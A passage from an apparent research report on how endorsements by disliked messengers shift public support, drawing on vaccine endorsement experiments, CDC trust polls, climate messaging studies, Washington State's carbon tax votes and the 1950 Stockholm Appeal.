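The second endorsement experiment ran in March and April 2021, after Trump had left office and many Americans had been vaccinated. The researchers questioned the 7,249 unvaccinated people in their sample. They tested endorsements from Trump, Fauci, President Biden, Barack Obama, the basketball player LeBron James and the Spanish-language newsreader Jorge Ramos, as well as two pairings with Fauci. None of the eight endorsements raised willingness to get vaccinated on average, and Biden's and Obama's lowered it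 by 9.7 and 10.9 points.

Biden's endorsement barely moved Democrats, but it lowered willingness to get vaccinated by 12.7 points among Republicans and by a similar amount among independents. Beforehand, 45 per cent of unvaccinated Republicans had been willing, so his endorsement put off more than a quarter of them. Trump's endorsement lowered willingness by nearly as much, 11.4 points, among unvaccinated Democrats, 79 per cent of whom had been willing. At the time, neither man's word could affect whether the vaccine passed its safety review.

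The loss among Democrats from Trump's endorsement was less than half what it had been six months earlier. His departure from office may explain some of the drop, but so may the change in the sample, because many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had been by then. Obama also appears to have put off some Democrats, which is harder to explain and surprised the researchers. They suggest that the Democrats still unvaccinated may have had weak ties to the party, or may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

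The effect of Fauci's endorsement also changed, from a gain of 5.5 points in October to a slightly negative effect, indistinguishable from zero, by spring. Trump had attacked him after losing the election. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found in August 2026 that 50 per cent of Americans were confident that Fauci had given them trustworthy health information, down from 55 per cent in April, before he refused to answer questions from a Senate committee. A messenger whom both parties accept can become partisan within months, so a coalition should not rely on an old poll of its messenger's standing.

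### Endorsements that changed nothing

Endorsers had no detectable effect in some settings. Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) found none in experiments they ran in March 2020, reported in *Partisan Endorsement Experiments Do Not Affect Mass Opinion on COVID-19*. The parties had not yet divided over the pandemic response. Baxter-King and colleagues cite surveys from that month in which 89 per cent of Democrats and 84 per cent of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings. By the autumn, only about half of Republicans still supported travel restrictions, while support among Democrats remained higher.

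The null result fits the earlier finding by Druckman and his collaborators that people rely more on party endorsements once party leaders are far apart. It suggests that an unwelcome messenger reduces support less while an issue is new, though it can't show whether that messenger will help make the issue partisan later.

Research outside the United States supports the same conclusion about timing. *Despite misinformation, low trust, and conflict in Somalia, high demand for vaccines* describes an endorsement experiment in several Somali cities. None of the endorsements changed willingness in the first survey, when very few people were hesitant. The paper's full title also reports a negative effect from endorsements by non-state authorities, a loss that did not depend on American party politics.

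### What Trump's endorsement gained

Trump's endorsement made Republicans 10.3 points more willing to be vaccinated in October 2020, less than half the loss among Democrats. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink, Chu and colleagues (2022) showed unvaccinated Republicans, whom health officials most wanted to reach, endorsements by either Republican or Democratic politicians. Those who saw Republican politicians reported vaccination intentions 5.7 per cent higher than a neutral control group and 7.0 per cent higher than those who saw Democratic ones.

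In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) divided 387 unvaccinated Trump voters between a Trump group, an expert group and a control group. Those who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85 per cent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether they intended to have it. This is a relative increase, and the increase in percentage points is much smaller. The estimate is also imprecise because the groups were small.

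Baxter-King and colleagues found almost no gain among unvaccinated Republicans that same spring, at 1.8 points. The results may differ because they only told people that Trump had endorsed the vaccine, whereas Robertson and colleagues showed him doing it. People may need to hear a messenger make the case before they are won over, even though the messenger's name alone is enough to drive away existing supporters.

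In a trial that measured vaccinations themselves, *Using Donald Trump's COVID-19 Vaccine Endorsement to Give Public Health a Shot in the Arm*, Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues (2022) ran a 27-second YouTube advertisement featuring Trump's endorsement in randomly chosen counties in October 2021. They estimated that it produced 103 extra vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 across 1,014 counties, at roughly a dollar each.

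The trial did not estimate losses separately. By that autumn only about two in ten American adults remained unvaccinated, and Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to have been vaccinated early. Few of the people who disliked Trump still had a decision to make, so his endorsement could persuade Republicans with little risk of putting others off. A campaign can sometimes get the same advantage by waiting until its existing supporters have signed, voted or donated before it brings in a messenger they dislike. This works only when the commitment is hard to reverse, as vaccination is, and not for volunteers, who can leave at any time.

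### What facts did instead

Baxter-King and colleagues also tested messages that named no politician. In October 2022, they told vaccinated adults without the latest booster that infections would probably surge that winter and that the CDC considered vaccines and boosters the best protection. The message raised the share intending to get a booster by 8.3 points, with similar gains among Democrats and Republicans. Among parents of vaccinated children, it raised the share intending to get their children a booster by 16.2 points, the largest effect of any message in the project, with or without an endorser.

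The other three information experiments had no detectable effect on anyone. In September 2021, for example, unvaccinated adults did not become more willing to get vaccinated after learning that the Delta variant was as contagious as chickenpox, whether the information came from a friend, a doctor or the CDC. The researchers conclude that people still unvaccinated by then were very hard to persuade.

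The results fit persuasion in parallel, but the evidence is imprecise. In two of the five information experiments, the researchers could not rule out a ten-point gap between the parties. One vaccination requirement, proof of vaccination to attend a team's game, also split them. It raised willingness by 13 points among Democrats but had no effect among Republicans. Still, no factual message hurt the campaign nearly as much as Trump's or Biden's name did, so facts are the safer choice for a campaign whose priority is to keep its existing supporters.

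### Trust in the health agencies since 2025

An experiment shows the effect of one line of text in a survey. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s tenure as Secretary of Health and Human Services is a longer and less controlled case. Kennedy, a former anti-vaccine activist whom many supporters of vaccination distrust, took office in February 2025 and has since run the agencies that recommend vaccines, including the CDC.

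Democrats had been the CDC's strongest supporters. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,205 adults in March and April 2026, found that 34 per cent of Democrats trusted the agency's health recommendations, down from 92 per cent a year earlier. Trust among Republicans rose from 63 to 67 per cent. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, asked a narrower question about vaccine information and found a slower fall among Democrats, from 88 per cent in September 2023 to 64 per cent in September 2025 and 55 per cent in January 2026.

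Democrats still believed in vaccines after losing trust in the agency. In the Harvard poll, 96 per cent of them called childhood vaccines very or somewhat safe, and 91 per cent supported requiring the vaccines for school. They could rely instead on doctors, professional associations and long experience. Support is likely to be less steady when a campaign's supporters know of the danger only through the campaign.

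However, trust also fell in agencies that Kennedy did not run. Between 2025 and 2026, it dropped from 80 to 66 per cent for state health departments and from 82 to 70 per cent for local ones. In August 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people's confidence in their own health care provider had barely changed in two years, from 88 to 87 per cent, while confidence in the CDC had fallen from 72 to 61 per cent. An ally that the public sees as part of the same system may therefore lose trust because of a messenger it did not choose, though much less than the organisation that the messenger leads.

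These polls cannot isolate Kennedy's effect. The published figures compare the share of people who trusted an agency at different dates, so they do not show how many individuals changed their minds. There was also no comparable country without Kennedy to measure against, and other things changed at the same time. In The Washington Times (2025), Annenberg's director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, attributed the decline to Democrats who had thought more highly of the agencies under a Democratic president. On that view, the CDC would have lost some Democratic support under almost any Republican appointee.

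The agency's advice changed as well. In January 2026 the administration announced a childhood schedule that, together with changes begun in October, cut the number of diseases targeted for routine vaccination from 17 to 11. Among Democrats who had heard about it, 80 per cent told KFF that it had made them trust the agencies less. They may have been judging the advice on its merits, whereas the people who read Trump's name in 2020 were judging the same vaccine as everyone else. The timing in the Harvard series also suggests that Kennedy's name was not the only cause of the loss of trust. In spring 2025, when he was already in office, 92 per cent of Democrats still trusted the CDC, and their trust collapsed during the following year, as the new leadership acted.

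If that reading is right, supporters may tolerate an unwelcome figure at first but leave once he starts to change what the organisation recommends. A coalition would then risk more by giving him a say over its policy than by letting him endorse a policy it has already settled.

### The acetaminophen warning

On 22 September 2025, at a White House event with Kennedy, Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol (acetaminophen, known as paracetamol in Britain), saying it would raise their babies' risk of autism. Researchers had not established that the drug causes autism, and medical groups objected. The episode differs from a campaign about a well-supported danger, but it shows who accepts a new warning from a partisan source.

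In a KFF poll the following week, 57 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats said the claim was definitely or probably true, according to Reuters. KFF's *Poll* (2025) found that 4 per cent of adults thought it definitely true and 35 per cent definitely false, with the rest in between. Axios' *Most Americans unsure about Trump Tylenol warning* (2025) reported that even Republicans who leaned towards believing it mostly chose "probably".

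A single poll taken after the announcement cannot show how much of the 45-point gap between the parties Trump caused. Without the same question from beforehand, we cannot tell whether Democrats became more sceptical because of him or had never believed the claim. They had also heard doctors reject it. An experiment that randomly assigned people to hear the same warning from Trump or from a medical body would separate his effect from these other explanations.

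Behaviour changed more clearly. Jeremy Faust of Harvard Medical School and Michael Barnett of Brown University studied emergency department records up to 7 December 2025, covering 88,857 visits by pregnant patients and 853,216 by comparable women who were not pregnant, according to HealthDay. They compared the actual number of acetaminophen orders with the number expected from earlier trends. Orders for pregnant patients fell by 10 per cent, while orders for the other women did not change, The Public's Radio reported. Because the drop was sudden and did not appear in the comparison group, the briefing is a much better explanation than a general shift in prescribing.

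The records show that a warning can change what people do even when most of the public doubts it, perhaps because skipping a painkiller seems an easy precaution. They cannot show whether patients refused the drug or doctors hesitated to order it, or which party anyone supported. Polls of belief would have missed the change in behavior. Similarly, a campaign's supporters could keep believing in a danger but stop acting on it.

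### How large a loss to plan for

When a named politician whom supporters strongly dislike endorses an action on an issue the parties already contest, a reasonable planning range is a fall of 10 to 27 points in the share of those supporters willing to take it. The better starting guess is 10 to 13 points, which is based on several results. Willingness fell by 11.4 points among Democrats with Trump's endorsement in spring 2021, by 12.7 among Republicans with Biden's, and by 10.4 among Democrats when Trump appeared alongside Fauci. The 27-point figure is for a bad case, and it comes from a single result in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when the endorser controlled the approval process.

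The range applies only to supporters who dislike the messenger. If a campaign has 1,000 supporters and 400 of them strongly dislike the politician it is considering as a messenger, a loss of 10 to 13 points means 40 to 52 people, and a loss of 27 points means 108. The other 600 may stay or become slightly more supportive, so a campaign that measured only average support would see a much smaller change.

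The loss could be close to zero if the issue is new and the parties have not yet taken sides, as in March 2020, or if most supporters have already done what the campaign asked. It is likely to be nearer the top of the range if the messenger would control the remedy, or if supporters suspect that the messenger gains from a rushed decision. The figures come from answers given minutes after reading one line of text, so they do not measure whether a loss fades in a week or grows as the news repeats the messenger's name.

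The vaccine experiments concern willingness to accept an injection, which asks more of people than agreeing that a danger exists. None estimated the loss of belief in the danger itself. The nearest evidence is that Democrats kept their belief in vaccines after most had stopped trusting the CDC, which suggests that belief in a danger falls less than willingness to act.

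## Estimating what is gained and lost by recasting a cause: climate change

Climate change offers better evidence than vaccines on whether a messenger can make people doubt the danger itself, because pollsters have asked Americans about it since the 1980s. Campaigners and researchers have also tried recasting the cause through a papal letter, appeals from military leaders, a message about jobs and, in Washington State, a carbon tax designed to please conservatives.

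### Democratic advocates and Republican doubt

Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that leading Democrats contributed to this by championing the issue, which led Republicans to see belief in warming as the other side's position. If they are right, the climate cause lost people who had accepted the danger. Robert Inglis's case is different, since he had dismissed the science from the start.

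Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They used computer analysis of news coverage to measure possible causes of scepticism, including messages from party leaders. Scepticism among Republicans and in the country as a whole moved with the leaders' messages, especially those of Democrats.

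Evidence of this kind could reflect coincidence. Fourteen years of quarters give at most 56 data points, and many other possible causes of doubt were growing over the same period. Conservative think tanks were attacking climate science, the 2008 recession gave people other worries, and the parties came to dislike each other more. Any two series that rise for twenty years will look related. Merkley and Stecula measured several possible contributors, but ones they left out could still explain the pattern. Democrats may also have spoken up more because doubt was spreading.

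The group of people who called themselves Republicans also changed. If 50 out of 100 Republicans accept the science and 20 of those 50 leave the party, 30 of the remaining 80 accept it. A poll of Republicans would then show acceptance falling from 50 to 38 per cent, although nobody had changed their mind. But party-switching cannot explain a rise in scepticism across the whole country, where Merkley and Stecula also found the link.

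They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, varying the party cues. Random assignment deals with the problem of coincidence, but the experiment can't show how much of a two-decade shift came from such cues.

In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) compared American conservatives' doubts about climate change with their doubts about evolution. How much news conservatives followed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Political leaders therefore seem to be an important source of doubts about climate change. However, conservatives who follow the news hear Republicans denying the problem as well as Democrats proclaiming it, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

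The effects may also be small. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues barely changed most people's policy views when they appeared as they do in real news reports. However, Skytte studied policy views, not belief in a danger, and small effects could still add up over many years.

The climate cause probably lost some Republican believers because of its close association with Democrats, but nobody has established how many. The loss would have been gradual, so a survey in the week after a politician's speech would have missed it. A coalition with supporters in both parties has the most to lose this way, because whichever party's leaders become its main advocates, some of its supporters belong to the other party.

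### The Pope's encyclical

On 18 June 2015, Pope Francis released *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a letter of authoritative Catholic teaching) that called climate change a global problem and stressed its harm to the world's poor. Many conservatives disliked this message but had reason to trust the leader of a socially conservative institution. Supporters of climate action hoped he would persuade them, especially those who were Catholic.

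*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) drew on telephone interviews with 1,381 Americans in the week before the encyclical's release and another 1,374 two weeks after it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Penn study* (2016) reported that 71 per cent of Catholics believed in climate change both before and after the encyclical.

Most Catholics had not heard of the encyclical. About 40 per cent had, and only 23 per cent of those had heard about it at Mass, or about 9 in every 100 Catholics. Many priests never mentioned it. Right-leaning politicians and commentators had attacked the encyclical before it came out and questioned the Pope's competence to write it, so some conservatives probably heard the criticism before they heard the Pope's message.

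*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* reports that liberals who knew about the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than liberals who did not, while conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives. Among the most conservative Catholics, those who knew about it rated the Pope's credibility on climate change about half a point lower on a five-point scale. Li told the Inquirer that the encyclical had "backfired" with conservative Catholics, who defended their beliefs by trusting the Pope less on the subject.

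This comparison has a serious weakness, because nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the encyclical. In a hypothetical group of 100 very conservative Catholics, 40 follow politics closely, have long doubted climate science and rate the Pope's credibility on the subject at 2.5. The other 60 pay little attention and rate it at 3. If only the first 40 hear about the encyclical and nobody changes their mind, a survey would still find a half-point gap between those who knew and those who didn't. The estimate also rests on few people. Of the 711 Catholics surveyed, at most about 285 knew of the encyclical, and only some of them were very conservative.

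A panel study reduces the problem by questioning the same people twice, so researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. Asheley Landrum and colleagues used the 602 of the original 1,381 people who agreed to a second interview after the encyclical's release. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals* reports that knowing of the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious people thought climate change was, but raised the Pope's credibility on the issue, mostly among liberals. On the question of harm to the poor, Catholics who knew of it rated his credibility no differently from Catholics who didn't. Landrum said that the Pope had "excited his base".

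The panel therefore gives less reason than the half-point gap does to think the encyclical hardened conservatives. But the panel also has weaknesses, because people still found out about the encyclical by themselves and fewer than half of the original sample came back. The two studies also share their first round of interviews, so they are not independent tests.

Both studies found that existing supporters of climate action did not withdraw their support. Liberals who knew of the encyclical were, if anything, more concerned about climate change, even though the Catholic Church opposes abortion and same-sex marriage. They may have liked Francis more than they liked his church, so the case is a poor guide to how supporters would react to a messenger they detest.

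If anyone lost credibility on climate change because of the encyclical, it was Pope Francis. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Rally Broad Support for Climate Change* quotes the researchers' view that conservative Catholics' political identities and group norms outweighed their deference to the Pope. A coalition that recruits a respected conservative may gain less than it hoped if followers lose trust in that person on the coalition's issue. Li could not tell whether Francis's credibility on other matters also suffered.

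### The Green New Deal label

A policy's name can become a party cue even when no politician is mentioned with it. The Green New Deal, a resolution introduced in the House of Representatives in 2019, combined clean energy with better-paid jobs, stronger unions and money for higher education. Early on, when few people knew of it, 81 per cent of registered voters supported the idea, including 57 per cent of conservative Republicans. By April 2019, 59 per cent had heard of it, and Republican support had fallen steeply while Democratic support remained fairly high. McConnell (2022) recounts these surveys, by Gustafson and colleagues, in *'The Green New Deal' as partisan cue* and then tests the effect of the name.

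In early 2021 she asked 1,203 residents of rural counties in eleven western states to rate a policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive). A control group read about a policy that would cut greenhouse gases, create millions of jobs and invest in infrastructure. A second group read the same description with the name "the Green New Deal" attached. A third group also read that a changing climate would bring water shortages, wildfire damage and heat waves to the region.

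The name lowered support by 0.64 points. McConnell reports this as 9.1 percentage points, which is 0.64 divided by 7. This figure measures a shift along a scale, not the share of residents who turned against the policy, so it is not comparable with the vaccine results. The table shows average support for each group. The last column adjusts for people's other answers, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two averages.

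| Respondents | Description only | With the name | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 6.2 | 6.0 | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Republicans | 3.2 | 2.4 | −0.93 |
| Neither party, or no answer | 4.3 | 3.6 | −0.56 |

Support fell most among Republicans, but on average they already opposed the policy without the name, so much of the fall came from opponents becoming more opposed. Among people in neither party, support fell from just above the neutral point of 4 to just below it, so the name seems to have put off people a campaign might have won. Democrats, who made up most of the existing supporters, stayed close to 6. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to about 0.6 points, but support hardly changed among Democrats who read the name along with the local warning.

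Adding the local warning reduced the overall loss only from 0.64 to 0.53 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fewer than 1% of the people McConnell's survey tried to reach completed it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between versions fair, though people who ignore surveys might react differently to the name.

McConnell suggests that in some places it may be better to discuss the policy's contents without using its name. A campaign can drop a slogan this way and lose little, although its opponents may keep using it.

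### Generals, Republicans and business groups as messengers

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested the same appeals from different messengers on 1,850 people recruited through Mechanical Turk in July 2018. Everyone read an appeal to cut greenhouse gas emissions through energy efficiency and renewable energy. Half read that climate change threatened national security, and half that it threatened the environment. The appeal was attributed to military leaders, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, climate scientists or, as a baseline, "some groups".

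When Republican leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans' belief that climate change threatens the environment rose by half a point on a five-point scale, and their support for renewable energy laws rose by half a point on a seven-point scale. When Democratic leaders made the same appeal, Republicans' agreement that human-caused climate change is a hoax rose by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

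Democrats hardly reacted to any of the messengers. When no messenger was named, their support for the laws was 6.4 out of 7. Attributing the appeal to Republican leaders raised support by 0.14 points when the subject was security and lowered it by 0.13 when it was the environment, but both changes could be due to chance. Attributing it to military leaders did make Democrats more likely to see climate change as a security threat.

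Bolsen and colleagues attribute the lack of movement among Democrats to a ceiling effect, meaning that their support had little room to rise. It had plenty of room to fall, however, and didn't. Whichever version of the Republican leaders' appeal Democrats read, the results rule out a drop of more than about half a point in their support for the laws, allowing for the margin of error. This is some of the most reassuring evidence in the climate research for a coalition worried about losing existing supporters.

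The individual results deserve less weight. The researchers marked a result as significant if a change that large in that direction would occur by chance one time in ten. They marked both rises and falls, so about one comparison in five would qualify by luck. With 56 comparisons for each party, luck alone would produce about 11 significant results per party. The researchers found 10 among Democrats and 14 among Republicans.

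Republican leaders put off few Democrats, whereas Trump's name had put off many from a vaccine. One reason may be that Democrats dislike unnamed "Republican leaders" less than one famous man, which would fit Nicholson's finding that politicians' names divided people when party labels did not. The endorsement was also surprising. A party known for doubting climate change had little to gain by warning about it, so Democrats had no obvious reason to suspect a false alarm. Trump, by contrast, had an obvious interest in a vaccine before the election. A coalition could therefore expect to lose fewer supporters when a messenger's warning goes against their own side's interests.

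Attributing the security appeal to experts did not always make it more persuasive. Support for renewable energy laws was 0.31 points lower when climate scientists made the appeal than when "some groups" made it, and belief that climate change is happening was 0.41 points lower. Readers may have thought that scientists were straying outside their subject. Bolsen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Myers and others found that a security framing angered people who already doubted climate change, so a framing designed to win over a new group can irritate that group instead.

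*Whose policy is it anyway?* (Diamond and Zhou, 2021) tested messages about a clean energy policy on 2,145 people in a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a message at once to find out which ones matter. The messages presented the policy as a way to tackle climate change or to create jobs, and came from a business, environmental or labour group. The jobs framing worked best when a business or environmental group delivered it. Messages that persuaded one party did not cause backlash in the other, and often raised its support too.

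Existing supporters therefore remained supportive when a business group made the case for jobs. This is a fairly mild test, though, because Democrats may disagree with business groups without feeling the hostility many felt towards Trump.

### Washington State's two carbon taxes

In survey experiments, opponents don't advertise, allies don't issue statements and nobody has to pay the tax. Two votes in Washington State show what happens in a real campaign.

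In November 2016, voters in Washington State decided on Initiative 732, the first carbon tax to appear on a ballot in the United States. Yoram Bauman, an economist who also performs as a stand-up comedian, led the campaign with a small organisation called Carbon Washington. According to *Who Joined the Pigou Club?* (Anderson, 2017), an early draft of a study of the vote, Carbon Washington wanted the votes of moderate Republicans and reasoned that they would accept a market-based policy if the government did not spend the revenue.

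The tax would have started at $15 per ton of carbon dioxide, risen to $25 the next year and then climbed slowly to $100. In return, the state would have cut its sales tax from 6.5 to 5.5 per cent, reduced taxes on manufacturers and topped up the federal tax credit for low-paid workers by a quarter. The campaign had changed both the remedy and the framing to suit a new constituency. The ballot title described the measure only as one that "concerns taxes", and the text below it did not mention climate change.

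The state's existing climate coalition, the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, wanted instead to spend carbon revenue on green jobs, health and poorer communities. Its members included environmental groups, unions and racial justice organisations. Late in 2015, the Alliance asked Carbon Washington to discard the more than 350,000 signatures Carbon Washington had gathered and work on a joint bill. Carbon Washington agreed, but submitted the signatures after several weeks without progress. The state Democratic Party, labour and social justice groups and several influential environmental organisations then opposed the measure. The Sierra Club, one of the country's best-known environmental groups, took the position "Do Not Support".

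These allies objected to the policy and to how Carbon Washington had written it, not to a disliked messenger. They feared that the tax would leave a hole in the state budget, which the Department of Revenue estimated at about $200 million a year. The Sightline Institute, an environmental think tank, found flaws in that forecast but still expected a loss of nearly $80 million. The allies also believed that carbon revenue should pay for progressive priorities, and that Carbon Washington had failed to consult the communities most exposed to pollution.

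The left was divided over the measure. Audubon Washington, a conservation group, contributed $1.25 million to support it, and many local Democratic chapters and about two dozen current or former Democratic state legislators backed it. Only three Republican legislators did.

The measure lost by 59 to 41 per cent. Because ballots are secret, Anderson estimated each party's support by comparing about 6,900 precincts, the small districts in which votes are counted. Precincts that voted more Democratic for president also gave the tax more support, and the presidential vote alone accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in support between precincts. *Soren Anderson, Michigan State University*, a page from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, gives his estimates as 67 per cent support among Democrats and Greens and 7 per cent among Republicans and Libertarians. These estimates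 are approximate because they assume that people with the same politics vote in much the same way wherever they live.

Two years later, the environmental left put its own carbon price, Initiative 1631, on the ballot. Vox (2018) described its backers as trying to do almost everything the opposite way. They had the support of the groups that had fought I-732 and planned to spend the revenue, but their initiative also lost. The figures for spending and votes come from Bauman's own account, Stand-Up Economist's *Papers about I-732 and state-level carbon taxes*.

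| | I-732 (2016) | I-1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the revenue | Returned through tax cuts | Spent on environmental projects |
| Environmental left | Mostly opposed or withheld support | Wrote and funded it |
| Western States Petroleum Association | Neutral | Spent $30 million against it |
| Yes vote | 41% | 43% |

Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, compared the two votes. They found that ideology, measured by how precincts voted on other initiatives, explained 90 per cent of the variation, and that the prospect of higher energy costs explained part of ordinary voters' opposition. In a 2019 version, they add that conservatives preferred the first measure and liberals the second. Recasting the policy therefore moved both groups in the expected directions, but the gains on one side came with losses on the other, and total support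 barely changed.

The 2019 version also estimates that the campaigns reduced support by 20 points. A survey taken before anyone has argued against a proposal can therefore greatly overstate its support in the final vote.

### Whether the allies' opposition defeated I-732

Would I-732 have passed if the state Democratic Party had backed it? An experiment during the campaign shows that party leaders' positions could affect voters. In *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018) randomly assigned 504 prospective voters to read either that Democrats endorsed the measure and Republicans opposed it, or the reverse. Both descriptions used real endorsements, because each party had politicians on both sides. The researchers then ran a second version with 1,178 people, after publishing their plan in advance.

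Democrats supported the tax more than Republicans did in both conditions, but the gap was wider when Democratic leaders endorsed it. According to Bolsen and colleagues' description of the study, Republicans were more likely to support the tax when Republican leaders endorsed it, so at least part of the narrower gap came from Republicans. The gap alone doesn't show how many Democrats withdrew their support when their own leaders opposed the tax, which is the figure a coalition would most want.

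The experiment also tested whether people were following their own side's norms. The endorsements changed what participants thought other members of the parties believed, and this change statistically accounted for the effect on their own support. Norm-following is a plausible but unproven explanation, because those perceptions were not randomly assigned. Believing in climate change did not weaken the effect of the endorsements, and people who knew more about the policy were more divided.

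In the real campaign, few voters seem to have known what the leaders thought. Anderson reports that Ben Silesky, who managed the Carbon Washington campaign, believed only a small fraction of voters had heard of I-732 in the final weeks. In an October 2016 Elway poll, 61 per cent of Democrats supported I-732, 9 per cent opposed it and 30 per cent were undecided. If more Democrats had known that their state party opposed it, more of them would probably have been against it by then.

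The vote figures give a rough idea of how large an effect the opposition would have needed to decide the result. In the average precinct, about 56.5 per cent of voters chose the Democratic or Green presidential candidate. If 67 per cent of them and 7 per cent of everyone else backed the tax, total support would be 41 per cent, which matches the result. With support among other voters unchanged, the measure would have needed 83 per cent of Democratic and Green voters, 16 percentage points more, to reach half the vote.

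Those votes could only have come from people who were still undecided in October or from the few who already opposed the tax. If decided Democrats stuck to their answers, the 30 per cent who were undecided split into roughly 6 percentage points for and 24 against. The allies' opposition would have had to account for about two-thirds of those 24 points. That is possible, but voters who are unsure about a complicated tax have other reasons to reject it. Republican support also fell, from 19 per cent in the same poll to an estimated 7 per cent, and Republicans are unlikely to have been following the Democratic Party's advice.

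The wording of the measure may also have lost it some Democratic votes. In another October poll, KOMO News and Strategies 360 asked respondents about the ballot text and later about limiting or taxing carbon "in order to fight climate change". On the second question, Democratic support rose from 63 to 78 per cent, while Republican support fell from 22 to 17 per cent and Republican opposition rose from 56 to 80. The questions differed in policy as well as framing. Even if 78 per cent of Democrats and Greens had voted for I-732, it would have received only about 47 per cent of the vote.

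The allies' influence might also show up in the communities they spoke for. The Sierra Club had argued that I-732 neglected communities of colour, but after Anderson allowed for the presidential vote, support was higher in precincts with more racial and ethnic minority residents. These precinct averages don't show how individuals voted, but they give no sign that the organisations' objections turned their communities against the measure.

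The 2018 vote is the closest available test of how I-732 would have done with the allies' support, and that support added at most two points overall. The test is imperfect because the oil industry spent heavily in 2018 and the policy was different. The evidence as a whole suggests that the allies' opposition lost I-732 some votes but probably did not defeat it.

The allies mattered more for what they could bring to a campaign. Carbon Washington spent $1.9 million in 2016, while the allies raised $15 million for their own measure two years later. I-732 lost the allies' money and cooperation, but they and most Democratic voters still believed climate change was dangerous and still supported taxing carbon.

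It lost them by courting a constituency that barely responded. Anderson and colleagues forecast that neither measure would have passed in another state, so their work does not prove that courting the left would have worked better. The Kleinman Center's *The Politics of Carbon Taxes at the State Level*, a summary of Marinescu's research, suggests only that a broad progressive coalition "may be" the most effective route in other liberal states. But with Republican support at about 7 per cent, a campaign there would have had few conservative votes to lose by taking that route.

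## Judging the danger of a discredited partner: nuclear disarmament

Unlike Carbon Washington's allies, who turned against it over the design of a tax, Cold War campaigners against nuclear weapons fell out over whom to work with. Some of the largest organisations calling for disarmament followed the Soviet line, and Western campaigners who feared the bomb just as much had to decide whether to cooperate with them. They risked losing members, allies and public standing. Nobody ran experiments on the early campaigns, so most of the evidence comes from letters, petitions and official hearings. It shows who refused to cooperate more clearly than how many people changed their minds.

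### The Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950, the committee that became the World Peace Council later that year met in Stockholm and launched a petition against atomic weapons. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist, Nobel laureate and communist, led the committee. Signers demanded an absolute ban on the weapons, enforced by strict international control, and called any government that used them first a war criminal.

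Marx Memorial Library's *The Threat of Nuclear War and the Stockholm Appeal*, a sympathetic account, puts the total at 273,470,566 signatures, reportedly including the whole adult population of the Soviet Union. Romerstein's *The World Peace Council and Soviet "Active Measures"*, a hostile pamphlet by a US congressional staff member from the early 1980s, says the Council's own congress claimed 500 million that November. Neither number measures persuasion, because few Soviet citizens could safely have refused to sign. Signatures from freer countries are more informative. Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* reports strong support in France and Italy and more than a million signatures in Britain, where the Communist Party was far weaker. Most of the British signatories cannot have been party members, so the campaign reached people outside the communist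 movement.

The Soviet Union nonetheless backed it. Romerstein cites a November 1949 resolution in which the Cominform, the body that coordinated communist parties for Moscow, instructed those parties to enlarge the peace movement and described it as "headed by the Soviet Union". The Marx Memorial Library, which has no wish to discredit the Council, reports that the Council rejected pacifism and the non-aligned peace movement and condemned "the American invasion of Korea". The United States dismissed the petition as a propaganda trick.

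Western listeners also had reason to be suspicious of the proposed remedy. The United States and its allies had the stronger nuclear arsenal and the Soviet Union had more soldiers, so an immediate ban would have weakened the West more. Bone explains that Moscow wanted prohibition first, while Western governments insisted on inspection and control before anyone disarmed. Moscow would have wanted a ban however dangerous the bomb was, so its support gave Western listeners almost no evidence of the danger, but it did give them grounds to doubt that the ban was fair.

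Many Western campaigners responded by avoiding communists altogether. Pro-Soviet groups were hostile too, calling pacifists defeatists and accusing supporters of world government of serving American imperialism. Bone thinks that staying free of communists sometimes displaced every other aim.

Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, declined to endorse the Council's second appeal, launched in Vienna in January 1955. He argued that governments would build the bombs again once a war began. Although he was firmly convinced of the danger of nuclear weapons, he also distrusted a ban because it was "a policy much encouraged by Russia".

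### Who would sign beside a communist

Russell thought communists' cooperation might be especially valuable, but he told a correspondent in January 1955 that he would want to secure non-communist support before approaching the *Daily Worker*, Britain's communist newspaper. He feared the campaign would otherwise look communist.

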